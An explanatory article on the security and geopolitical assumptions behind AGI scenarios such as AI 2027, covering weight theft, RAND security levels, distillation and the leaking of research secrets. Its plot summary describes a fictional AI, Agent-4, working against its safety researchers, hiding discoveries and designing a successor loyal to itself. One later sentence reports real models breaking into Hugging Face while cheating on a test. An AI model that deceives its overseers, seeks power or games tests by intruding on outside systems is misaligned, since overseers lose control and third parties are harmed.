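# Security and geopolitical assumptions in scenarios of AGI in the late 2020s

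## The scenarios and what they assume about states, companies and security

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Since 2024 several authors have published detailed scenarios in which it arrives in the late 2020s. The plots are similar. An American company leads, a Chinese rival follows within months, and both governments come to see AGI as a matter of military survival. The endings depend partly on how fast AI improves and partly on assumptions about security and geopolitics. These assumptions cover whether China can steal the leading American model, how far behind its own models are, how many chips it has, when the state takes charge of the companies, and whether the rivalry turns violent.

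### The authors and their aims

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay, on 4 June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He forecasts AGI by about 2027, followed by a decade of algorithmic progress in a single year as AI automates AI research, but he mainly argues that the United States must guard this technology from China. Two months later, in *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objected that the essay's claim that AGI is imminent rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

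Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story, on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher whose 2021 scenario had foreseen chip export controls and $100 million training runs. The co-author Eli Lifland is a top-ranked competitive forecaster, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. They describe their goal as "predictive accuracy", though they concede that "much of this is guesswork", and they recommend neither of their two endings. They wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

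A November 2025 note in *AI 2027* explains that 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They consider the scenario much better grounded up to the end of 2026, because until then they could mostly extend existing trends. Nearly all the geopolitical events happen after 2026.

Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* recommends reading it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction. Later work by the same team departs from it in places. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant from early that year, the leading company has two American rivals only one month behind. The team's later *AI 2040: Plan A* describes what it wants to happen rather than what it expects. As Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, the United States and China strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence,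 AI far beyond the best humans in every field, until 2040. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted co-author Thomas Larsen on spreading development over "maybe a decade or so".

Anthropic, an AI company that competes with Chinese developers, published the policy paper *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* on 14 May 2026 to argue for tighter limits on China's access to chips and models. The paper sketches one future in which American models lead Chinese ones by 12 to 24 months and another in which they lead by only a few months. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, attacks the paper's premise that the next two years will decide the contest. It points out that Anthropic's chief executive had put the arrival of transformative AI at 2026–2027 in a similar essay of January 2025.

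*Europe 2031* (June 2026), by a group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, is a warning in the form of a novella and is "not meant to be a prediction". It borrows its format from *AI 2027*. In the story, the US government rations frontier AI by country from 2029 and moves in 2031 to seize ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines.

### Five terms

A model's *weights* are the learned numbers that make it up. They are stored in an ordinary computer file, about 3 terabytes for the model China steals in *AI 2027*, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. *Algorithmic secrets* are unpublished know-how about building and training models. They are harder to guard because they can be short enough to tell someone aloud. *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, compares them to the methods of trading firms, where an hour's conversation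 could give away a firm's whole advantage.

*Compute* is the computing power of chips suited to AI. Developers need it to train and run models and to try out new ideas. *Export controls* are limits that the US and its allies place on selling advanced chips, and the equipment to make them, mainly to China.

The *research speed-up* is how many times faster a developer makes algorithmic progress with AI help than without it. At a speed-up of 1.5, one week of work yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. The figure covers only better methods. *AI 2027* estimates that these account for about half of AI progress and added compute for the other half, so a tenfold research speed-up makes AI as a whole improve only about five times faster. The speed-up also makes good ideas run out sooner.

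Much of the plot of *AI 2027* depends on how much automated programmers speed up AI research, and Inference Magazine disputes the scenario's figures. Its review argues that researchers at the leading companies already have more ideas than they have chips to test them on, so automated programmers would mostly add to the experiments waiting for chips. It estimates that a superhuman coder would speed up research by a factor of between 1.2 and 3. In *AI 2027* the factor is 4 by March 2027, and later systems raise it to 25 and then 50.

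### The plot of AI 2027

AI 2027 calls the leading American company OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent to avoid singling out real companies. OpenBrain's models are named Agent-1 to Agent-5. In early 2026, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's research 1.5 times as fast, but the company's security could not withstand an attack by a determined state.

In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind and China has about 12 percent of the world's compute. The General Secretary, previously suspicious of software companies, begins to nationalize Chinese AI research. Companies immediately start sharing findings, and over the next year the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent. More than 80 percent of new chips go to a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese intelligence plans to steal OpenBrain's model weights but expects to succeed only once, so it has to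 decide whether to take Agent-1 or wait for a better model.

In AI 2027, China waits for a more capable model before stealing OpenBrain's weights. By January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. In February, OpenBrain shows the model to the government, and the president decides against nationalizing the company but adds security requirements to its defense contract. The requirements come too late to stop Chinese agents, who use an insider's credentials to copy the weights in under two hours. The president responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious damage because DeepCent's development zone has cut its outside connections. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

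The US government becomes more closely involved with OpenBrain month by month. Military and intelligence personnel join the company's security team after the theft, and in May its defense contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on its models. By August OpenBrain has a 25-fold research speed-up, while DeepCent, two months behind, has a 10-fold one. The White House draws up plans to take data centers from other American companies and give them to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. It also asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centers. Chinese overtures about arms control produce no agreement, while hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC supplies more than 80 percent of America's AI chips.

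In September OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times* in October, and amid the outcry the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The committee must decide whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 with DeepCent close behind. The story splits into two versions at this vote, which is 6–4 in both.

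In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to it. By November, DeepCent is three months behind and China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, but the US president declines. During 2028, the AIs on each side persuade their governments to build up new weapons. In 2029 they broker a peace that serves only themselves, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills humanity with biological weapons.

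In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain at first keeps Agent-4 running under closer watch, then shuts it down once researchers catch it hiding its discoveries, and rebuilds from weaker models whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, so in November 2027 the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent. China considers war, but the larger stock of chips slowly restores the American lead, and in July 2028 the two countries' AIs negotiate a treaty that averts war. The committee still controls the most powerful AI in the world.

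### Situational Awareness on security, China and the state

Aschenbrenner argues for a similar conclusion but puts more emphasis on algorithmic secrets. *Lock Down the Labs* treats the theft of weights as a danger for the years just before AGI, and the leak of algorithmic secrets as an emergency already under way in June 2024. Thousands of barely vetted people knew the secrets, and Google DeepMind, perhaps the best protected company, placed itself at level 0 on its own security scale of 0 to 4. He predicts that the companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He estimates that guarding the secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute, whereas export controls perhaps triple the cost of compute for Chinese developers.

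The theft Aschenbrenner fears most is China taking the weights of an automated AI researcher just before AI progress becomes self-reinforcing, which would erase the American lead. *AI 2027* later dramatized this scenario. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years would give the United States enough time to get safety right, but one or two months would not. China might also build power plants and data centers faster, so it could win just by matching American models. The companion chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, holds that superintelligence will confer a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival, and that China is still a serious competitor.

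The risk of theft is also Aschenbrenner's argument for involving the government. He cites an unnamed security expert who judged that China could probably still steal the weights after an all-out private effort to protect them, if it made this its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project would bring the probability below 10%. Aschenbrenner expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the president postpones nationalization, and officials gain influence through contracts and a joint committee.

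### How the assumptions depend on one another

Each of the scenarios' assumptions leads to the next. Compute determines how long the best Chinese models lag behind the best American ones, because a developer with fewer chips trains smaller models and tests fewer ideas. Theft shortens the lag. When the lag is short, slowing down looks like losing the race, and because neither side believes it can accept losing, the state steps in, first to protect the developers and then to manage them.

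Six months after the theft of Agent-2's weights, DeepCent is running the model but still advances at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly for lack of compute. As AI speeds up research, each month of lag also represents more progress. OpenBrain works at ten times its unaided pace in June 2027 and at 25 times in August, so a two-month lag in August represents 20 to 50 months of ordinary algorithmic research. The six-month lag of mid-2026, at a speed-up between 1.5 and 2, represented nine months to a year. On these figures, China's lag shrinks in time but grows in ability, and both governments have reason for alarm. With the more modest speed-up that Inference Magazine expects, a lead of a few months would still represent only a few months of research. The review also questions whether better AI would give one country a decisive advantage, since a country with new weapons would still face existing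 deterrents.

Other accounts give different causes for a close race. In Anthropic's, Chinese developers can stay close without needing to steal model weights, by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centers, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In the AI Futures Project's variant, two American rivals are one month behind OpenBrain, which would feel pressure to hurry even if China were far behind.

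### What falls due, and when

An assumption can still be right even if an event based on it doesn't happen by the predicted date. The theft in *AI 2027* happens when a model can triple the pace of research, so slower progress would delay both the motive and the theft. As of 5 December 2026, the first three dates below have passed, the fourth is current, and the rest are in the future.

| Assumption | Scenario | Due |
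|---|---|---|
| American companies leak key AGI breakthroughs to China | Aschenbrenner | June 2025 to June 2026 |
| China has about 12 percent of the world's compute, and its best models trail by about six months | *AI 2027* | Mid-2026 |
| China's leader commits to the race and starts to merge AI companies into a state project | *AI 2027* | Mid-2026; complete about a year later |
| The US Defense Department scales up direct contracts with the leading company | *AI 2027* | Late 2026 |
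| China steals the weights of the leading American model | *AI 2027* | February 2027 |
| US cyberattacks on the Chinese project fail, and forces move around Taiwan | *AI 2027* | February 2027 |
| Staff at the leading company need security clearances | *AI 2027* | May 2027 |
| Washington plans to seize rival companies' data centers and to strike Chinese ones | *AI 2027* | August 2027 |
| Officials and executives jointly oversee the leading company, and a two-month Chinese lag weighs against slowing down | *AI 2027* | October 2027 |
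| The president pools American compute in one company | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | November 2027 |
| The US government runs some form of AGI project | Aschenbrenner | 2027 or 2028 |
| Policy on chips and distillation decides whether the American lead is 12–24 months or only a few | Anthropic | 2028 |
| Superintelligence gives its holder a decisive advantage, and the rivalry ends in a deal between two powers | *AI 2027* | 2028 or 2029 |
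| The United States rations frontier AI among its allies | *Europe 2031* | 2029 |

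## Theft of model weights

The next major event in *AI 2027* is the theft of Agent-2's weights in February 2027. This part of the scenario assumes that a top intelligence service could steal a leading American model in early 2027, and that the Americans could then stop it from stealing the next ones.

### The five security levels

Most discussions of weight theft use a scale from RAND (2024), an American public policy research organization. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes by the attacker's money, time, people and existing access. A system at a given security level (SL) can probably stop attacks of the matching class or weaker.

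| Level | Attackers it should stop | Budget | Time | People and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Days | Hobbyists with no access to the company |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Weeks | Individual hackers or small groups with their own tools |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | Months | About 10 experienced people, or an insider |
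| SL4 | Standard operations by state hackers and intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million | About a year | About 100 specialists with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Several years | About 1,000 specialists, years ahead of publicly known methods |

The budgets can overstate the cost to a state, because an intelligence agency already owns most of the tools it needs and so spends far less than the total on one more operation.

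SL3 is the first level that requires defenses against insiders. RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2, which has no particular defense against its own staff. To reach SL3, the company has to give fewer people access to the weights and make those who keep it work through software that hinders copying. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. RAND counted 38 ways to steal weights, from bribery to an armed break-in, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against other targets. The experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals could do but disagreed much more about states, so the requirements for SL4 and SL5 are less certain.

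RAND requires only that a system "likely" stop its attackers. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario by one of its co-authors, requires a company at a given security level to have a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching attacker from stealing its best model's weights in under two months.

Even a company that passes the test could lose its weights to a patient state. If the state makes ten independent attempts, each with a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The company could also be vulnerable to a theft that takes three months.

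### The timetable

Dean estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 in December 2024, and that Google might be at level 3. He assumed that about 1,000 employees at the leading companies worked directly with model weights, which made insiders hard to guard against. He expected little improvement in 2025, because broad access helps research and China's DeepSeek was already giving away the weights of models not far behind the American ones.

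| Date | OpenBrain's level | DeepCent's level | Size of the leading model | Research speed-up, OpenBrain | Research speed-up, DeepCent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2 | 1 | 4 terabytes | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 3 | 8 terabytes | 2 | 1.5 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 4 | 10 terabytes | 5 | 4 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 4 | 8 terabytes | 25 | 10 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 5 terabytes | 1,000 | 200 |

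By 2026, in this forecast, American companies have models that noticeably speed up AI research, and their lead over China becomes worth protecting. China improves its security at about the same time, but because it fears that American hackers will sabotage its new state project. Without that project, DeepCent's jump from security level 1 to level 3 would be mostly unexplained.

After the theft, the US government helps OpenBrain raise its security from level 3 to level 5 in about 12 months. Dean expects China to reach level 5 a few months earlier, because it starts government-backed security in 2026 and gathers its computers in one zone, while the American data centers are spread out.

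### File size and upload limits

A thief who works over a network has to get the whole file out of the data center. The leading model is largest in April 2027, at 10 terabytes. Taking it in 60 days requires moving about 1.9 megabytes a second, the speed of a slow home internet connection. If the company can keep all unexplained outgoing traffic below that rate, the theft takes longer than 60 days.

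Data centers normally have far more capacity than this. In *AI 2027*, one data center's outgoing connections can carry roughly 100 gigabytes a second, enough to send 10 terabytes in under two minutes. If the defender closes most of those connections, the theft takes months instead of minutes, which gives security staff much more time to notice it. A larger model would take even longer to steal.

The company can do this because people mostly need a model's answers, and text takes little bandwidth. At six characters a word, 1.9 megabytes a second is about 300,000 English words a second. RAND also treats the growing size of models as an advantage for the defender, but notes that commercial models have to be online around the clock, which limits how far a company can isolate them. A cluster used only for internal research is easier to close off than one that serves millions of customers.

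An upload limit gives less protection if models shrink. Dean expects AI-driven research to make models more efficient during 2027, bringing the leading model down to 5 terabytes by December. The limit would then have to fall by half, to about 1 megabyte a second, when the weights are most valuable. Agent-2 is about 3 terabytes in the story, although the supplement puts the leading model at 8 terabytes two months earlier. At an upload rate of 5 terabytes a month, a 3-terabyte file could be stolen in 18 days.

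Brown, Rivera and colleagues argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that attackers can compress the weights, which makes theft easier than the original file size suggests. Upload limits also do not stop a thief who reaches the hardware in person.

### What the theft gains China

In the story, Chinese intelligence has spent years placing and recruiting people at OpenBrain. The theft relies more on speed than on stealth, and an AI agent monitoring network traffic notices an unusual transfer too late. Russia tries to steal the model around the same time but fails because it has not done enough to infiltrate the right places.

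OpenBrain is at SL3 by then, a level not meant to stop a state. Going by the scale, one would expect a serious attempt by a capable state to succeed. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 variant, China has spies in all the leading American companies and again steals Agent-2.

Model weights are valuable because training them is expensive. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost and needs only chips to run the model and its design, which is easier to obtain than the weights. The thief can also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

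The main benefit of theft for DeepCent is faster research. Stealing Agent-1 in early 2026 would have raised China's research speed by nearly 50 percent. Agent-2 can triple OpenBrain's research speed, so Chinese intelligence gains a lot by waiting a year.

The theft helps DeepCent only temporarily. By Dean's figures, DeepCent's research speed-up is 75 percent of OpenBrain's in December 2026 and 80 percent in April 2027, soon after the theft, but falls to 40 percent by August and 20 percent by December. DeepCent has stolen only Agent-2, and OpenBrain goes on to build Agent-3 and Agent-4. DeepCent also lacks the chips to get as much out of Agent-2 as OpenBrain can. In August it has 10 percent of the world's compute and OpenBrain has 20 percent, and this gap is the main reason DeepCent still moves at only half the pace. In the scenario, the theft makes the race close, but China would need much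 more compute to win.

### Whether China would steal again

Some readers objected that China should be able to repeat the theft, since it has had spies inside OpenBrain for years and OpenBrain builds both Agent-3 and Agent-4 before reaching security level 5. AI 2027 treats the choice between one theft and several as a toss-up. It depicts only one because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another theft much harder, and because China, only two or three months behind, would gain too little to justify the effort.

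The main obstacle to stealing weights in *AI 2027* is the limit on upload speed. After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of its fast connections, so a similar attempt on the 10-terabyte Agent-3 would take more than three months. That delay would not reliably stop a top-priority operation with $1 billion and 1,000 specialists. The scenario relies on American intelligence to notice preparations for such an operation.

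A three-month delay protects a company best when AI is improving very fast. Agent-3 appears in March 2027 and Agent-4 in September, so a copy of Agent-3 that took from June to September to extract would be out of date by the time the theft was complete. If new generations came two years apart, the same copy would stay useful for much longer.

The argument that China would gain too little is less convincing. A two-month lag in August represents years of ordinary research, so newer weights would be very valuable even to a developer with too few chips. Smaller models and better compression would also make a second theft easier. If the first theft succeeds and AI research speeds up as the scenario assumes, several thefts seem at least as likely as one.

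### The workshop polls

Dean based several of his estimates on two anonymous, unpublished polls at AI security workshops organized by FAR.Labs, a research space in Berkeley. The first poll was held on 16 November 2024, and 27 of the 30 workshop participants answered it.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 (78%) | 4 | 2 |
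| No AI company will reach SL5 for its weights unless the law requires or strongly rewards it and the US government helps | 17 (63%) | 5 | 5 |
| With AI security as its top defense priority and over $100 billion, the government could bring a whole frontier AI project to SL5 in under six months | 6 (22%) | 6 | 15 |

The second poll, held online on 23 January 2025, had ten participants and a response rate of 90 percent, so perhaps only nine answered. Respondents gave a 47 percent chance that the US government would discover a 2027 theft of frontier weights within a month. They gave a 33 percent chance that the government would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months of learning that China had stolen a model with a perfect score on Cybench, a set of hacking problems. They also gave a 41.5 percent chance that a data center the size of OpenAI's Stargate project would meet SL5 before 2028.

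The forecast is more optimistic about American security than these respondents were. In it, the government learns of the theft within four weeks and OpenBrain reaches level 5 around the end of 2027. The respondents thought each of these slightly less likely than not. Dean argues that rapid AI progress in the scenario would bring the government in sooner. That is reasonable, but it makes the security timetable depend on the scenario's fast AI timeline. He did allow for a slow response in one respect, giving the government 12 months rather than six.

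These small polls give only a rough idea of opinion. The 27 respondents had chosen to attend a workshop on AI security, which probably drew people already worried about theft. Even if they had been a random sample of security specialists, the 78 percent would be compatible with about 59 to 89 percent among specialists as a whole, and the 63 percent with about 44 to 78 percent. With nine or ten answers, one person can shift an average by several points, so the gap between 41.5 and 47 percent means little.

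The polls show that a group of people who knew the subject considered the companies' defenses weak in late 2024, and most of them thought SL5 was beyond what a company would do alone. The polls aren't evidence for a theft in February 2027 in particular, because the question covered theft by any state from any American frontier company over about five years.

Other work on SL5 also suggests that December 2027 is early. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart described a task force of about 40 people that aimed to make SL5 possible for American AI companies within three years, or by about May 2028. Companies would still have to adopt it after that. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group now works with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies. The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model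 weights* estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, proposes a national program covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. This fits the majority view in the first poll that companies would need the government's help.

### Weight security in 2025 and 2026

The companies have given outsiders little information about how secure they are, apart from Google DeepMind's low rating of its own security in 2024. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies in which they promised stronger protection for more dangerous models, but RAND found that such policies did not yet contain concrete security plans.

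In July 2025 about 50 people from government, industry and research met in Washington to discuss AI and cybersecurity. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), participants thought that security at many AI labs was still closer to that of a university or startup than to the protection given to sensitive national technology. They worried that the labs could take a long time to discover a break-in, or might learn of it only from someone else.

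A year later, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reached a similar conclusion. Its 2026 report on automated AI research said that well-resourced state hackers could steal model weights and that AI companies could not prevent it. IFP recommends that the government build a small, highly secure data center to which companies could move their most sensitive models. It cites a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a trial version and $277–345 million for a larger one. These sums are far below the $100 billion in the workshop question because the data center would only run finished models, which is a much smaller job than protecting a whole company with all its researchers and training clusters.

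A hacking incident in July 2026 exposed weaknesses at OpenAI, though no foreign state was involved. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's own models used at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems to break into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test.

All this is consistent with Dean's forecast of level 2 at the end of 2025 and level 3 at the end of 2026. Neither level is supposed to stop a state from stealing weights. But the outside assessments are too general to show whether the leading companies have moved from level 2 to level 3, so this part of the forecast remains unconfirmed even though its date has arrived. The predicted theft is still two months away.

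As of 5 December 2026, no state was publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading American model. However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of large-scale copying through distillation, which does not require the weights.

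The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Skilled state hackers usually stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them, and many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. The thief has reason to keep a theft secret, the company may fear for its reputation, and its government may not want to reveal what it knows.

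Suppose someone thought there was a 20 percent chance that a state had already stolen a leading model, and that only three in ten such thefts would have become public by now. Hearing of none should lower the estimate only to about 15 percent. The lack of reports is stronger evidence against a theft like the one in *AI 2027*, where the company notices almost at once and the president retaliates with cyberattacks. Those events would be hard to keep secret for long.

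## Distillation and the leak of research secrets

A Chinese developer can try to catch up without copying an American model's weights. It can distill the model by training its own on the American model's answers, steal algorithmic secrets, or acquire similar know-how legally by hiring people and reading papers. A defense against one method often does nothing against the others.

| Method | What the taker gains | How easily the victim notices | What defense costs |
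|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | A complete model, even one its developer has not released | Hard with a skilled state, though a transfer of several terabytes can give the thief away | Isolated storage and upload limits: expensive, but mostly confined to data centers |
| Distilling outputs | Part of a released model's abilities | Fairly easy: the developer receives every request, though under false names | Screening accounts: moderate, with some trouble for honest customers |
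| Stealing secrets | Methods that can improve many later models | Very hard: a conversation leaves no record | Limits on what each researcher knows, and eventually on travel and private life: slower research |
| Hiring people and reading papers | Similar methods, often with people who can apply them | Easy: most of it happens in the open | Publishing less and paying staff to stay: less exchange with other researchers |

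A stolen method can stay useful for longer than stolen weights, which are useful at once but soon fall behind newer models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who had stolen this technique before publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every language model they built afterward, though they would still have needed chips, data and good engineers.

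The inventors did publish that technique, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Hiring can also transfer unpublished work, because many employees could probably reproduce it from memory, as Dean points out in the security supplement to *AI 2027*. The transfer becomes theft if they bring confidential files with them.

### How AI 2027 models secrets

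Dean ranks a company's findings from the past month by usefulness and considers the top 10 kilobytes of text, or about 1,700 words. To reach a given security level for secrets, the company needs a 95 percent chance of keeping the attacker corresponding to that level from getting more than 1 kilobyte of this text.

He rates OpenBrain's protection of secrets at level 2 in December 2026, one level below its protection of weights. In early 2025 he thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important findings out of a leading American company.

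Dean writes that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, and compares 1 kilobyte with 2 terabytes a month, but those figures give a ratio of two billion. A ratio of a million would fit a 2-megabyte secret, such as a program of about 50,000 lines. The correction strengthens his argument. An upload limit strict enough to delay the theft of a 10-terabyte model by two months would still let the month's 10 most important kilobytes through in about five milliseconds.

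Protecting secrets therefore depends mainly on people. Dean estimates how many employees are authorized to see more than a tenth of the most useful 20 kilobytes of secrets from the past 30 days, and how many of those employees are leaking to the other country, as spies or under coercion.

| Date | OpenBrain staff with access | Leaking to China | DeepCent staff with access | Leaking to the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
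| December 2024 | 1,000 | 5 | 200 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 1,500 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 2,000 | 20 | 400 | 3 |
| April 2027 | 300 | 3 | 300 | 1 |
| August 2027 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| December 2027 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The starting rate of 0.5 percent roughly matches the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project. Dean raises it to 1 percent for 2026 because he expects governments to take more interest in AI.

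By his own definitions, a single leaker is usually enough to breach the standard, because each person with access knows more than 2 kilobytes of the best material and the standard allows a loss of only 1 kilobyte. Cutting the number of leakers from 20 to 3 therefore helps much less than removing the last one. In the forecast, China has at least one source inside OpenBrain until August 2027, yet it stays about six months behind until it steals the weights. Either the secrets are worth less than Aschenbrenner's estimate of 10 to 100 times as much compute, or DeepCent lacks the chips to use them.

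Dean drew on the small online poll of January 2025 for part of this. Its ten participants gave a 51 percent chance that a US government project with 200 top researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if it chose its staff to avoid this. For a Chinese project the figure was 32 percent. If every researcher carries the same independent risk, these answers imply about one compromised person in 280 for the American project and one in 525 for the Chinese one. At Dean's rate of 1 percent, a group of 200 would have an 87 percent chance of including a spy. He was describing a company with ordinary hiring, so a higher rate makes sense, but ten opinions cannot establish either number. The date for the estimate of 20 leakers has now arrived, but nobody outside the intelligence services can check it.

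### The cost of keeping secrets

The RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draws on a May 2025 workshop and follow-up work with 20 specialists. It lists 44 ways to obtain secrets, most of which also work for stealing model weights. Six are specific to secrets, including drawing researchers out in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and getting information from former employees. The specialists worried most about spying through people. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

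The report adapts RAND's five security levels to the protection of research secrets. The first two levels mostly require ordinary good practice, such as encrypting devices and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At level 3, a company classifies its documents, monitors staff for unusual behavior and bans personal devices from AI research, which starts to slow people down.

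At level 4, which is meant to stop ordinary state operations, researchers work in soundproof rooms without wireless internet. They have to report relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel. They also have to take vacations, so that colleagues who stand in for them might notice irregularities. Level 5 confines the work to approved sites, possibly with living quarters, and bars anyone from working in more than one of the most secret compartments. The compartment rule is especially awkward in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

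Specialists with an intelligence background mostly considered the advanced physical measures essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Hardly anyone disputed that strong protection would be costly, but the specialists disagreed about whether a given company's secrets justify the disruption.

*AI 2027* avoids much of this problem by having AI take over the research, which lets OpenBrain cut the number of people with access from 2,000 to 100 within a year. Without that automation, a company would have to keep its secrets from many of the people who need them for their work. OpenBrain's last security upgrade also looks too fast. In Dean's table, the company goes from level 3 in August 2027 to level 5 in December, although his text puts level 5 in 2028. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the facilities, staff vetting and separate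 suppliers needed for level 5 can take years to arrange.

### The Ding case

The case against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows how hard it can be to tell state espionage from private theft. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft for taking thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

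In August the judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions and upheld the others. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding had founded a company in China in 2023 and applied to a Chinese government talent program. Prosecutors pointed to documents about reproducing Google's computing platform for China. But the judge found no proof that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Business Today, 2026).

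On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The US government continued to treat the case as a national security matter. In October it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing the conviction.

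The case shows that one employee could remove a large amount of confidential material from one of the better protected companies. It does not show that Chinese intelligence has 20 sources in such a company. It is also little evidence for or against Aschenbrenner's prediction that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China by June 2026, because Ding's documents described computing systems and he started his company before Aschenbrenner made the forecast. No such leak had become public by December 2026, but a successful one might well stay secret.

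### Reports of distillation

AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A strong model can also grade a weaker model's attempts at a task, which gives the weaker one feedback to learn from.

OpenAI first raised the matter privately with officials after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. On 12 February 2026 it told a House committee that DeepSeek was using new, disguised methods to get around its defenses, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically, The News reported.

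Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described three campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic linked the accounts to these companies through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Lawfare noted in April that Google had reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models.

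The White House took up the accusation in April and made it more specific in July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on OpenAI's GPT systems.

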